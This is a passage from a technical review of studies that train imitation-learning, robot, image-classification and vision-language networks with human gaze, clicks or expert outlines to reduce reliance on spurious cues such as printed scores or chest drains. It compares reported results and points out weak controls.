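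Saran and colleagues also report that gaze raised scores by an average of 571% when the cue was present. Nearly all of that average comes from one game, Hero, where the network scored 110 without gaze and 10,038 with it. The median gain was 49% with the cue and 47% without it, so in a typical game gaze helped about as much in both cases.

They also ran a control that replaced the gaze maps with maps of motion on the screen. It used games without the cue and a learning method that has to infer the player's actions from the images. With 300 minutes of play, gaze raised scores by an average of 344% and motion by 213%. Again, one game, Centipede, accounts for the difference. Without it, the average increases are 101% for gaze and 108% for motion.

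### Drivers in virtual reality

Biswas and colleagues studied confusion that arises without a deliberately added cue. They began with a network that had learned to drive in a simulator from an automatic driver. It sometimes stopped at a red light, then set off when the opposing traffic moved, while its own light was still red.

They recorded seven licensed drivers wearing a virtual-reality headset with a built-in eye tracker. After discarding some drives because of motion sickness and recording faults, they had 17 drives totalling about 70 minutes. They used these to train the network further, with or without a loss that compares its outputs on images blurred in different places. The driving score in the table is the percentage of a route the car completes, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction, so the maximum is 100. The last column shows how much the network's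 attribution map overlapped with human gaze.

| Further training | Driving score | Overlap with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.01 | 0.13 |
| Human drives, gaze loss only | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Human drives, driving and gaze losses | 4.82 | 0.19 |
| Human and automatic drives, driving loss only | 7.81 | 0.12 |
| Human and automatic drives, driving and gaze losses | 9.61 | 0.18 |
| Automatic drives with artificial gaze, both losses | 10.76 | 0.13 |

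The networks that scored 7.81 and 9.61 trained on the same drives, so comparing them is fair, and the difference shows that gaze added 1.8 points. Biswas and colleagues do not report how much the score varies between training runs, so the reliability of that difference is hard to judge. They also do not say whether the car still set off with the opposing traffic, which would have been a more direct test of causal confusion.

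The last column shows that a network whose attribution map matches human gaze does not necessarily drive well. The network with the closest match drove worst by far, and the map of the one that drove best matched gaze no better than the original network's did.

### GABRIL in games

Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran the most careful test that used a printed cue. They recorded 1,160 minutes of expert play in 15 Atari games and compared GABRIL, which matches the network's activation to gaze, with plain imitation and seven other methods. For each method and game, they trained eight networks and tested each one 100 times.

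Scores in different games aren't comparable, so each method is measured by its percentage gain over plain imitation in the same game. For example, in Frostbite with the cue, plain imitation scored 991 and GABRIL scored 1,602, a gain of 62%. The table shows the mean gain across the 15 games, with the median in brackets.

| Method | Ordinary games | Games with the printed cue |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze map as an extra input (ViSaRL) | −11.8% (−6.1%) | −1.4% (−0.3%) |
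| Comparing outputs on blurred images (Biswas and colleagues) | 1.3% (1.2%) | 0.6% (−0.3%) |
| Coverage loss (Saran and colleagues) | 1.4% (0.1%) | 0.8% (−1.3%) |
| Second pathway for a gaze-masked image (AGIL) | 3.5% (6.2%) | 8.0% (7.2%) |
| Predicting gaze as a side task (GRIL) | 5.2% (1.8%) | 12.8% (8.6%) |
| Gaze-modulated dropout (Chen and colleagues) | 9.6% (7.1%) | 17.9% (15.8%) |
| Hiding random objects, no gaze (OREO) | 13.0% (9.9%) | 11.3% (7.0%) |
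| GABRIL | 13.0% (8.8%) | 27.1% (21.5%) |
| GABRIL and OREO | 21.9% (16.1%) | 29.3% (25.4%) |
| GABRIL and gaze-modulated dropout | 22.7% (21.2%) | 32.7% (27.0%) |

GABRIL's mean gain was about twice as large with the cue as without it. This is better evidence than a higher score alone, because it suggests that gaze helps specifically against the cue. But the cue still lowered GABRIL's scores by about 22% on average over the 15 games, compared with about 30% for plain imitation, so gaze prevented roughly a quarter of the loss. In DemonAttack, GABRIL's score fell by 61%. In RoadRunner and UpNDown with the cue, GABRIL did no better than plain imitation.

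The earlier coverage loss produced almost no gain in this comparison, whereas Saran and colleagues reported large gains. The reason for the difference isn't clear, because the two groups used different recordings and training set-ups.

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduced OREO and tested it on 27 Atari games with the printed cue. OREO groups the parts of an image into objects and hides whole objects at random during training, so the network can't depend on any one of them. Without gaze, it did as well as GABRIL in the ordinary games but much worse with the cue. Combining the two gave better results than either alone, probably because gaze indicates which objects deserve attention, while OREO hides them at random.

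GABRIL's good results with only 20% of the gaze data come from DemonAttack and Seaquest. These are the two games where it had its largest percentage gains without the cue, so the results may not be typical. The graphs show standard deviations at a fifth of their true size, which makes the results look much more consistent than they were.

The study has no control with shuffled or central gaze maps. The game images in these experiments show the number in the lower left corner, so a fixed blob in the middle of the screen, which contains no information about where the player looked, would also discourage a network from using that corner.

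### What the 179% and 76% mean

According to its abstract, GABRIL improves on plain imitation by about 179% more than other methods do in Atari games, and by 76% more in driving. These percentages compare gains, not scores. For example, if plain imitation scores 100, an existing method scores 110 and a new method scores 127.9, the new method's gain is 179% larger than the existing method's, but its score is only 16% higher.

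The 179% figure does not follow from the published averages. With the cue, GABRIL's mean gain is 27.1%, which is 112% larger than the gain from predicting gaze as a side task and 51% larger than the gain from gaze-modulated dropout. Without the cue, GABRIL's mean gain is the same as OREO's.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 71 minutes of expert driving in a simulator. They collected 20 drives for each of ten tasks that seemed especially likely to cause causal confusion. GABRIL improved on plain imitation by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new routes with different weather and lighting. If these gains are 76% larger than those of the next best method, which compares outputs on blurred images, that method improved on plain imitation by a little under 5%. The team trained only one network per method, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the gap. The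 driving test also had no planted cue.

### Robots in changed surroundings

Pani and colleagues tested gaze supervision on real robot arms. Twenty people operated the arms remotely while watching the robot's camera feed on a screen with an eye tracker, and produced 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. The researchers then trained a large vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. They added a loss term that penalized differences between the model's attention and the operators' gaze. The robot needed no gaze data after training.

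The experiments compared models with and without the gaze loss on 18 tasks, with 100 trials per task for each model. Half of the trials used the familiar set-up. The other half kept the instruction but moved the objects, changed the appearance of things nearby or added unfamiliar distractors.

| Trials | Success without gaze | Success with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar set-up | 55.8% | 66.8% |
| Changed set-up | 40.3% | 50.3% |
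| All | 48.1% | 58.6% |

Gaze improved performance by about the same amount in the original and changed set-ups. The changes lowered the ordinary model's score by 15.5 points and the gaze model's by 16.5, so the gaze model was better at the tasks but not clearly less sensitive to its surroundings. If the ordinary model had been failing because it relied on spurious background features, and gaze had corrected this, we would expect a larger gain in the changed set-up.

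The study does include good controls. On six of the tasks, Pani and colleagues replaced real gaze with other targets for the model's attention.

| Attention target | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Equal attention everywhere | 49.5% |
| Centre of the image | 55.5% |
| Computed saliency | 67.2% |
| Real gaze | 73.5% |

Real gaze did best on every task, and the uniform and central targets hurt performance, so regularization alone can't explain the gain. But computed saliency produced more than half of the gain. The saliency program is a model built to predict where people look in first-person video, so this result suggests that predicted gaze can provide much of the benefit of real gaze. Testing shuffled gaze would also have been useful, since operators may look at similar places in every trial of a task.

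Success depended heavily on the weight given to the gaze loss. On the same six tasks, a weight of 0.001 raised success from 59.5% to 73.5%, but a weight of 0.01 lowered it slightly to 58.0%, and a weight of 10 lowered it to 38.0%. (GABRIL's weight of 10 for Atari games isn't comparable, because its loss is on a different scale.) The other 12 tasks, which weren't used to compare weights, gained about 9 points on average. That is probably a better guide to the gain on new tasks than the 14 points gained on the first six.

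Some gaze targets could also have been more precise. An operator saw only one camera view at a time, so the software had to work out where the gaze would fall in the others. When it failed, as it did for 21% to 29% of the targets in the wrist cameras, it used the centre of the image. Central targets hurt performance when used alone, so handling these failures better might increase the gain.

Two further tests suggest that the benefit isn't specific to one model or to gaze recorded while people perform the task. A second robot model improved from 45.2% to 55.7% on six tasks. In a simulator, success rose from 57.9% to 69.6% with gaze from people who had only watched the demonstrations.

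### Gaze on objects instead of pixels

In *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance*, Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues (2026) present GRAIL, a system that turns a game image into statements about objects, such as "the player is close to an enemy", each with a probability. GRAIL multiplies each probability by a score for how much gaze the objects in the statement receive. Hand-written rules then turn the statements into actions, and training adjusts the weights of the rules.

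For a statement about two objects that get shares $a$ and $b$ of the gaze, the score is

$$s=1-(1-a)(1-b).$$

If the player's character gets 50% of the gaze, a nearby enemy 30% and a distant enemy 2%, the statement linking the character to the nearby enemy scores 0.65. The statement linking the character to the distant enemy scores 0.51, because gaze on the character raises the score of every statement that includes it. The method therefore separates relevant from irrelevant relations less sharply than the gaze separates the objects.

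Prabhakar and colleagues compared the same system with and without gaze in three games. Gaze raised the mean score from 2,519 to 6,308 in Asterix and from 24.6 to 30.0 in Freeway. The rise in Seaquest, from 454 to 502, is small compared with the variation between individual plays of the game. An ordinary network without rules or gaze scored 306 in Asterix, 29.7 in Freeway and 139 in Seaquest, so the rules made a large difference in Asterix and Seaquest.

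In Asterix, the version without gaze got worse with more demonstrations, while the version with gaze did not. Prabhakar and colleagues think the first version was learning spurious correlations, but they did not identify any or plant a spurious cue. The rules already exclude most possible cues, since a system can't use the printed number if its vocabulary has no word for it. A similar system for X-rays would need to recognize drains before gaze could reduce their weight, but anyone who can detect drains could leave them out of the rules.

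### What carries over to image classification

These experiments show that gaze can weaken a network's reliance on a known cue. But the printed number is an unusually easy case because it sits in a corner, usually away from the action, so even a coarse gaze map can separate it from the core features. A chest drain is harder to separate because it often lies close to the edge of the lung.

The players also had no reason to look at the number. In the experiment by Saran and colleagues they couldn't have, because the researchers added it to existing recordings. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also describe adding it to the training images, and seem to have used the same recordings for both versions of each game. Changing the number therefore couldn't have affected where the players looked, so gaze invariance held automatically. This isn't guaranteed for radiologists, who see drains and often have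 to check them.

In games too, a cue is harder to remove when it is in the same place as the evidence. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with networks that see several past frames and can work out the previous action from them, even without a printed number. In driving, for example, the way the road moves between frames reveals whether the car is already braking. Drivers have to look at the road anyway, so their gaze can't be used to teach the network to ignore this clue. The paper's remedy is to train a second network to guess the previous action from the first network's features, and to penalize the first network when the guess is right. Differences in contrast between hospitals' X-ray machines pose a similar problem.

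The size of the effect may not carry over to X-rays either. In a game, one wrong move changes what the network sees next, so a slight reliance on a spurious cue can ruin the game. A network diagnoses each X-ray separately, so the same reliance would change only borderline diagnoses. A 27% gain in game scores is therefore a weak basis for predicting how many more untreated pneumothoraces a network would find.

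To close the gap, researchers could first add a small marker to the corner of each X-ray, make it predict the diagnosis in the training set, and test whether gaze reduces reliance on the marker when it no longer predicts the diagnosis. They could then move the marker next to the lung edge and keep the same gaze recordings, to see how much the method depends on the marker's distance from the lung. Finally, they could record new gaze from radiologists who see the marker and have been asked to check it as they would a drain.

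## Results on everyday images and visual questions

Researchers can easily test whether a network relies on the background in everyday photographs by cutting out an object and pasting it onto a different background. Few studies that train networks on human attention have run this test. The best evidence comes from a study that recorded people's clicks, rather than their gaze, as they labelled images.

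### Gaze on very small pictures

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes, such as horses and ships. Each is only 32 by 32 pixels, so *Gaze-Guided Learning* used an AI program to enlarge them to 1,024 by 1,024 before recording gaze. The program turned each original pixel into 1,024 new ones, so it invented most of the fine detail that people saw.

Twenty people viewed the pictures in a virtual-reality headset with an eye tracker, for five seconds each. They looked freely at two pictures from different classes and then at one more from those classes, which was meant to draw their eyes to whatever distinguishes the two classes. The resulting dataset is called Gaze-CIFAR-10.

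The model converts up to 176 gaze positions into a list of features and combines them with the image network's features just before the final classification. It therefore needs gaze data for every test picture too.

| Image network | Accuracy without gaze | Accuracy with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 81.2% | 84.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.0% | 81.8% |
| MambaOut | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| RegNetY | 76.6% | 82.4% |
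| ConvNeXtV2 | 79.5% | 85.9% |

Every network improved with gaze, but the versions with gaze also had extra layers to train, and the study has no control with shuffled gaze. The baselines are also weak. Large pretrained transformers commonly exceed 98% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary fine-tuning, so better training might have improved accuracy more than gaze did.

The paper's title describes the method as avoiding "shortcut bias", and its main example is a network that associates people with the labels "bus" and "horse". The bus half of the example is puzzling, because the standard CIFAR-10 has no bus class. The evidence is attention maps, shown next to human gaze, for pictures that the plain network got wrong. A direct test would use pictures of horses without riders and people without horses. Gaze may not help much with the horse shortcut, because a rider sits on the horse and takes up many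 of the same few pixels.

The dataset also has a strong centre bias. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) scored an imaginary viewer who stares at the middle of every picture. One common measure, dynamic time warping, lines up two gaze paths in time and adds up the distances between them. The central stare came 65% of the way from staring at a corner to copying the person's gaze exactly on this measure, and 20% to 29% of the way on three other common measures.

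Pan and colleagues then used only class labels to train networks that process one small patch of a picture at a time and select the next patch. The closest match to human gaze had a distance of 784, worse than the central stare's 702. With the central stare's scores subtracted, the network with the most human-like gaze classified 58.5% of pictures correctly. The most accurate network reached 65.3%, but its gaze hardly resembled human gaze.

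These results mean that a network can match gaze on Gaze-CIFAR-10 fairly well just by favoring the middle of the image, where the object usually is, so any study that trains on this dataset should include a central blob as a control. They don't explain the accuracy gains in the table, which come from a different kind of model.

### Attention predicted by another network

ImageNet, the usual training set for image networks, has over a million pictures in its standard version, far too many for eye tracking. In *Teacher-generated spatial-attention labels boost robustness and accuracy of contrastive models*, Yao, Ye and colleagues trained a small "teacher" network to predict human attention and used it to label ImageNet. They trained the teacher on SALICON, a set of about 20,000 pictures with attention maps made by tracking people's mouse movements as they freely explored each picture.

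The main network then learned to predict the teacher's maps as a side task. Its main task was contrastive learning, which uses no class labels. The network sees two altered copies of each picture, for example with different crops, and learns to give them similar features. To test the features, Yao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them.

| Training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Contrastive learning only | 67.6% |
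| With the teacher's maps for ImageNet | 68.2% |
| With the original human maps for SALICON pictures | 66.4% |
| Ordinary training with class labels | 75.9% |
| The same, with the teacher's maps | 76.0% |

The gain for contrastive learning is small but larger than the variation between three training runs. The 0.1-point gain with class labels is within that variation. Directly using the human maps lowered accuracy, perhaps because they covered a separate and much smaller set of pictures.

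The side task made the network's features much better at predicting where people look. On a separate eye-tracking dataset, the correlation with human attention rose from 0.07 to 0.48. Accuracy changed by only 0.6 points, which suggests that accuracy and alignment with human attention are loosely connected.

The "robustness" in the title refers to accuracy on damaged pictures. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and similar damage, average accuracy rose from 34.0% to 34.7%, with gains on 18 of 19 types of damage. This is about the same as the gain on clean pictures. ImageNet-C also doesn't measure reliance on the background, because a blurred picture of a cow in a field still shows the field. The study didn't test swapped backgrounds or include a control with shuffled maps.

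The group behind EG-ViT, the gaze-masked transformer from the medical section, tried a similar substitute for recorded gaze. In *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used a saliency model to choose which image patches a transformer may use. The method needs no new gaze recordings, but it still depends on human attention data because the saliency model was trained on SALICON. During training, the method applies the mask only about half the time, because people sometimes look at the wrong thing for the task.

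Ma and colleagues measured shortcuts by inspecting Grad-CAM maps and counting how often the highlighted area had no significant relation to the picture's class. For example, a network that classified a picture as "house" while its map highlighted the sky would count as using a shortcut. The table shows results for two collections of photographs.

| Dataset and transformer size | Accuracy, plain → masked | Judged shortcuts, plain → masked |
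|---|---|---|
| FIGRIM, small | 95.1% → 94.8% | 43.4% → 35.1% |
| FIGRIM, base | 95.0% → 95.3% | 39.5% → 35.9% |
| FIGRIM, large | 95.6% → 95.1% | 55.5% → 48.9% |
| CAT2000, small | 85.5% → 86.9% | 30.1% → 23.1% |
| CAT2000, base | 86.3% → 87.4% | 26.1% → 14.2% |
| CAT2000, large | 87.9% → 89.3% | 31.5% → 16.8% |

Randomly placed masks hardly changed the share of judged shortcuts on FIGRIM (42.5%) and lowered accuracy to 93.2%, so the position of the mask mattered. Masks from real gaze reduced that share to 39.3%, a smaller drop than the saliency model's masks produced, but gave the best accuracy in that comparison (95.6%).

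The shortcut score depends entirely on attribution maps, which can look better even when the network still uses the background. Where masking lowered accuracy on FIGRIM, Ma and colleagues say the plain network benefited from shortcuts. That may be right, but only a test with changed backgrounds could confirm it.

FIGRIM is also an awkward dataset for this purpose, because its 21 classes are types of scene. The surroundings often determine what kind of scene a picture shows, even if the sky may be a poor clue to "skyscraper". Ma and colleagues show an example in which viewers look at the people instead of the scene, so their gaze marks a part of the picture that the label isn't about.

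### Clicks that annotators leave behind

Han, Choe and colleagues tested reliance on the background in *Neglected Free Lunch*. They noticed that people who label images already reveal where the object is. To label ImageNet, workers see a grid of pictures and click on the ones that show, for example, a French bulldog. The labelling software normally saves which pictures they chose but discards where they clicked.

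Han and colleagues repeated the labelling of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures and saved the clicks. One pass cost $24,000, or about 2 cents per picture. Recording the clicks during the original labelling would have cost almost nothing extra. For pictures where ImageNet supplied a box around the object, 83% of the clicks fell inside it. The software also recorded the mouse's path, but training used only the final click.

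Like Gaze-MTL, the method adds a side task to ordinary training, but its extra head learns to predict the position of the click. As a control, the researchers trained the same networks to predict a random point in each picture.

One test, the Backgrounds Challenge, pastes objects onto new backgrounds. The table shows how many points of accuracy a network loses when the background comes from a random class instead of the object's own class, so lower numbers are better.

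| Network | Labels only | With random points | With real clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| ViT-Ti | 12.1 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| ViT-S | 10.5 | 10.5 | 8.7 |

All three networks improved when trained with the clicks, but in the control, random points produced more than half of that improvement for ResNet-50 and nearly all of it for ViT-Ti. Only ViT-S shows a clear benefit from real clicks. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

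A second test, SI-Score, gives stronger support. It pastes objects onto other backgrounds and varies their size, position and rotation. Real clicks beat random points in all nine comparisons (three networks and three kinds of change), by 0.9 to 3.4 points. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, they beat random points by only 0.2 to 0.8 points. The clicks helped more when the background was not a useful clue, as expected if they reduced reliance on it.

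The researchers also tested COCO, a collection of photographs with several labelled objects each. Annotators had dragged an icon onto each kind of object they found, and 92% of the icons landed on the right object. The test erased objects from a photograph to measure how much the score for one object, such as a monitor, depended on others, such as a keyboard. The worst-case dependence score fell for all six networks, but only by 0.2 to 1.3 points from a starting point of about 47 to 52, so most of the dependence remained. For ResNet-50, the score was 47.6 with labels only, 47.3 with random points and 47.0 with icons.

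Clicks may suit this purpose better than gaze in one respect. Someone searching for a dog may also look at the leash and the owner, but will probably click on the dog. But a single click doesn't show the object's extent or evidence spread over several places.

Click maps supply more detail by having people mark the informative parts of an object. In *Learning What and Where to Attend* (2019), Linsley and colleagues collected nearly half a million such maps through an online game and found that training on them made a network more accurate and its features more like those people use. *Harmonizing the Object Recognition Strategies of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2022) compared 84 networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to match people less closely on which parts of a picture mattered. Training on human maps improved both the match and accuracy. The main results of both papers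 cover accuracy and similarity to people, but not how much accuracy a network would lose on a new background.

### First-person video

In *Gaze-VLM*, Pani and Yang (2025) trained vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, on recordings from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video. In these recordings, people wore a camera and an eye tracker during real tasks such as cooking or playing cards. The models had to describe what the wearer was doing or predict what the wearer would do in the next two seconds.

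The method adds up gaze over about 200 milliseconds. It shifts earlier gaze points to follow the objects as the camera moves, and drops points whose target has gone out of view. The result is a share of gaze $H_i$ for each patch of the image. Training then penalizes the difference between these shares and the model's attention $A_i$:

$$D_{KL}(A\,\Vert\,H)=\sum_i A_i\log\frac{A_i}{H_i}.$$

This is the coverage loss from Saran and colleagues with gaze and attention swapped. The swap makes the loss mainly penalize attention to places that people ignored, rather than inattention to places they looked at, as one would want for a spurious background object. For example, if two places each get half the gaze, a model that attends to only one of them has a loss of 0.69. A model that puts half its attention on a place with 1% of the gaze, and the rest on places with the other 99%, has a loss of 1.61.

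After training, 68% of the ten patches with the most attention fell within the area of human gaze, compared with 42% for the base model. For the best of five models, the similarity between predicted and reference descriptions of the next action also rose, from 0.653 to 0.751 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The same model with the added attention layers but no gaze loss scored 0.632, so the extra layers don't explain the gain.

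Pani and Yang also tested the models on a second set of first-person videos without retraining. Using gaze raised action-prediction scores by 5 to 9 points, slightly less than the 9 to 11 points on Ego4D. The gain carries over to other recordings, but like testing on data from a second hospital, the test doesn't show which features the models stopped using.

The result closest to a test of shortcuts is a count of invented details, since a model might mention a drink that isn't in the picture because drinks are common on kitchen counters. Evaluators who didn't know which model wrote each description found clearly invented or unrelated content in 41 of the base model's 200 descriptions and 28 of the gaze model's 200. With samples of this size, chance could plausibly produce that difference. A better test would remove a familiar object from the video and count how often each model still mentions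 it.

People tend to turn their heads towards what they are doing, which puts their gaze near the middle of the frame. The main experiments compare gaze with no gaze, so they can't show how well a map centred on the frame would do. In the later robot study by Pani and colleagues, central maps did worse than no guidance, which is some reason to think real gaze matters here too.

### Gaze as a guide to reasoning

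*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* has the most informative comparison of ways to use gaze with a vision-language model. The researchers recorded 7,109 trials in which 58 people answered questions about charts, counted objects or searched crowded pictures. Participants could zoom in and place markers, for example to keep track of what they had counted.

Qwen3-VL-8B learned to write out its reasoning, with the coordinates of the evidence beside each step, rather than to match a gaze map. For each training example, a larger model wrote a solution using the picture, the question and a list of the person's fixations, without seeing the correct answer. The researchers discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive or self-contradictory. Qwen3-VL-8B then learned to imitate the remaining solutions from the picture and question alone.

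The study compared six kinds of training example. Accuracy is the average over six public tests. The gaze match measures, in bits per fixation, how well the coordinates in the model's reasoning predict where people looked. A score of zero is no better than a uniform guess over the picture, and each additional bit doubles the predicted density at the places people looked. Predicting human gaze from other human gaze scores 1.97 bits.

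| Training examples | Accuracy | Gaze match (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gaze coordinates mixed with the person's spoken thoughts | 50.2% | 0.96 |
| A reasoning step for every fixation | 55.9% | 1.04 |
| The same, with fixations shuffled between examples | 55.8% | 0.01 |
| Steps for selected fixations only | 62.8% | 0.82 |
| No gaze | 64.2% | 0.71 |
| Gaze as a loose guide (GGR) | 65.3% | 0.84 |

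In the last condition, the Gaze-Guided Reasoner (GGR), the larger model could ignore fixations and use parts of the picture where nobody had looked. Its instructions were to trust the picture over the fixations if they disagreed.

Gaze worked poorly as a strict target. Requiring a step for every fixation gave the best match to human gaze, but accuracy was 8 points lower than without gaze and about the same as before training (55.5%). Shuffling the fixations did not change accuracy, much as random regions worked as well as human ones for HINT. People often look back at something to refresh their memory, and a model that copied every one of these glances tended to produce repetitive, confused output.

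The advantage of using gaze as a loose guide is harder to measure. GGR beat the version with selected fixations by 2.5 points, but the larger model wrote the GGR examples in one stage and the selected-fixation examples in three, which may explain part of the difference. Strict, selected and loose gaze ranked in the same order with two other small models. Those tests had no version without gaze, so they don't show whether gaze helped.

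The no-gaze examples also came from a single stage, so they are a fairer comparison, and GGR beat them by 1.1 points. In a separate control, GGR received misleading gaze in the form of shuffled fixations and scored 63.4%, 1.9 points lower than with real gaze. The published error margins of about 0.2 points come from testing the same trained model three times, and retraining it could produce larger differences.

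GGR's lead in accuracy disappeared after a second stage of training, which used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and used no gaze data. Both GGR and the no-gaze model reached 68.8%. The model first trained on examples that followed every fixation reached only 65.3%, so a poor first stage still lowered final accuracy.

GGR still matched human gaze more closely after this stage, at 1.15 bits compared with 0.99. Its written reasoning was also more reliable. When another AI model checked 1,500 answers from each model, a randomly chosen step made a supported claim and pointed to the right place 74.9% of the time for GGR, compared with 70.5% without gaze. Two people who reviewed a sample of 100 answers agreed with this checker 84% and 86% of the time. GGR also explored more of the picture before answering, while the no-gaze model did more to check an answer it had already reached.

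All six tests measure ordinary task accuracy, with no planted cue or shifted test set, so the study doesn't show whether gaze reduced reliance on spurious features. Better coordinates don't show this either, because a model can point at the correct bar in a chart and still take its answer from the title, or from what such charts usually show. Editing the bar and the title separately, much as Reich and Schultz edited the evidence in their test, would show which one determines the answer.

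## Alternatives to gaze: exact masks, group labels and automatic detection

Exact masks help test whether gaze could work, because a gaze map is a noisier record of where the evidence is. If exact outlines of a collapsed lung didn't stop a network from relying on chest drains, blurred gaze maps would be unlikely to.

### Outlines and boxes

In *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity*, Saab, Hooper and colleagues (2022) trained networks on image labels, boxes or outlines, a test that the gaze studies of pneumothorax left out. They used the SIIM-ACR X-rays, for which experts had already outlined every pneumothorax.

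Their main measure is the robust AUROC, which covers only the test images where the drain is misleading. It is the chance that a network gives a random patient with a pneumothorax but no drain a higher score than a random patient with a drain but no pneumothorax. A network that detected only drains would score 0. They repeated the experiment on photographs of skin lesions, where the task was to recognize melanoma. The test set reversed the links between melanoma and seven spurious features, such as hair, rulers and ink marks.

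| Training | Pneumothorax, all test images | Pneumothorax, robust AUROC | Melanoma, robust AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Image labels, extra weight on early mistakes (JTT) | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Image labels, groups guessed by clustering (GEORGE) | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Boxes | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Outlines | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

Outlines raised the robust AUROC for pneumothorax by 0.36, from 0.46 to 0.82, but the ordinary AUROC by only 0.02, so a standard test would have missed most of the benefit. The robust score is probably based on few patients. If drains were as common as in the original drain study, only about 44 of the 1,000 test patients had a pneumothorax without a drain. In addition, the published spread over three training runs is 0.000 for both image labels and boxes, which is hard to believe for separately trained networks. But the 0.36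 gain is too large for either problem to explain.

Outlines help because they change how the drain's pixels are labeled. In the hypothetical archive from the first section, 160 of the 200 X-rays with a drain show a pneumothorax. If each image's label applies to all its pixels, about 80% of drain pixels are positive, compared with 20% of pixels overall. With an outline, drain pixels are negative even in those 160 images, except where the drain crosses the collapsed area, so a network that marks drains as pneumothorax is wrong nearly every time.

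Saab and colleagues make a similar argument with mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another. Within the area labelled positive, the mutual information between spurious and abnormal pixels falls to zero as the labels approach exact outlines. This is true almost by definition, because every pixel in that area is then abnormal. The result doesn't prove that a trained network will ignore the drain.

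The melanoma results show how much precision matters. Boxes covered roughly 50% more of the image than outlines and included more of the spurious features, which is probably why they didn't help. Even with outlines, the network relied most on the spurious features that overlap the lesion. Hair always overlapped it, gel bubbles overlapped it in about half the images that had them, and ruler marks in about a fifth. Dark corners, which rarely touch the lesion, had the least effect. A gaze map with wide blobs is more like a box than an outline, so it will also cover spurious features close to the evidence.

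More precise annotations cost more, though less than one might expect. Saab and colleagues assume that a doctor who has found the abnormality needs one click for a label, two for a box and 45 for an outline. At one second per click and $100 an hour, boxes on 10,000 positive images add about $280 and outlines add $12,200. One second per click is optimistic, but ten extra seconds per box would still add only about $2,800. A project also doesn't have to outline every abnormality. Outlines for just 300 pneumothoraces raised the robust AUROC by about 20 points over image labels.

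### Why outlines have failed elsewhere

Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, used outlines from the same pneumothorax collection and did worse than ordinary training. They tried the gradient penalty from Ross and colleagues and a method called ActDiff. For each image $x$, ActDiff makes a copy $\tilde x$ in which it shuffles all the pixels outside the outline. It then adds

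$$\lambda\,\lVert o(\tilde x)-o(x)\rVert_2$$

to the loss, where $o$ is the network's internal features. The network therefore has a reason to ignore everything outside the outline.

The test used four sets of X-rays from older patients, other hospitals or both. The average AUROC was 0.764 with ordinary training, 0.751 with the gradient penalty and 0.696 with ActDiff. To find out what the outlines had missed, Parmar and colleagues averaged the gaze maps that Saab's group had recorded in 2021. Radiologists had looked at most of the lung area except the centre, and a radiologist confirmed that the outer part of the lungs matters most for pneumothorax. ActDiff's average rose to 0.759 with masks of this outer part, but only to 0.717 with enlarged outlines.

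With the wider masks, ActDiff only matched ordinary training. With about seven times as many images as well, both methods beat ordinary training on average, ActDiff by 1.6 points and the gradient penalty by 1.1. Ordinary training was still slightly better on X-rays from the original collection.

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, planted a spurious link and reversed it in the test data. In one task the hospital predicted an enlarged heart, and in the other the direction of the X-ray beam (front to back or back to front) predicted pneumonia. For the heart task, the mask was a large circle that excluded the image's edges. For pneumonia, the masks were boxes around the disease. The table also shows how much the mask overlaps the network's gradient map (shared area divided by total area).

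| Training | Hospital cue: AUROC | Hospital cue: overlap | Beam cue: AUROC | Beam cue: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| On masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask, a penalty on gradients of the difference between class scores | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

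Masks often helped here, but not by improving the attribution maps. With the beam cue, ActDiff raised the AUROC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. When the beam direction didn't predict the disease, ActDiff lowered the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60, so masks can hurt performance if there is no spurious link to remove. The scores on reversed data are probably too high for all the methods, because Viviano and colleagues tuned the methods on validation images with the same reversal.

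These findings are compatible with the gains from outlines. The networks that reached 0.82 had to produce the outline as their output, so marking a drain raised the loss directly. The other two studies still trained networks to predict the image label and added a penalty on gradients or features, which a network can often satisfy without changing its diagnoses. A network that draws outlines can also use the whole image to decide where to draw, for instance by comparing one lung with the other, whereas ActDiff discourages using the whole image.

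The position of the cue also matters. A drain lies mostly outside the outline of a pneumothorax, while a change of hospital or beam direction affects the whole image, including the area inside the mask. Parmar and colleagues didn't separate patients with drains from those without, so a network that had stopped using drains could even lose accuracy on their test sets.

The wider masks that restored the useful context also included the drain again, because a drain enters through the chest wall and crosses the outer part of the lung.

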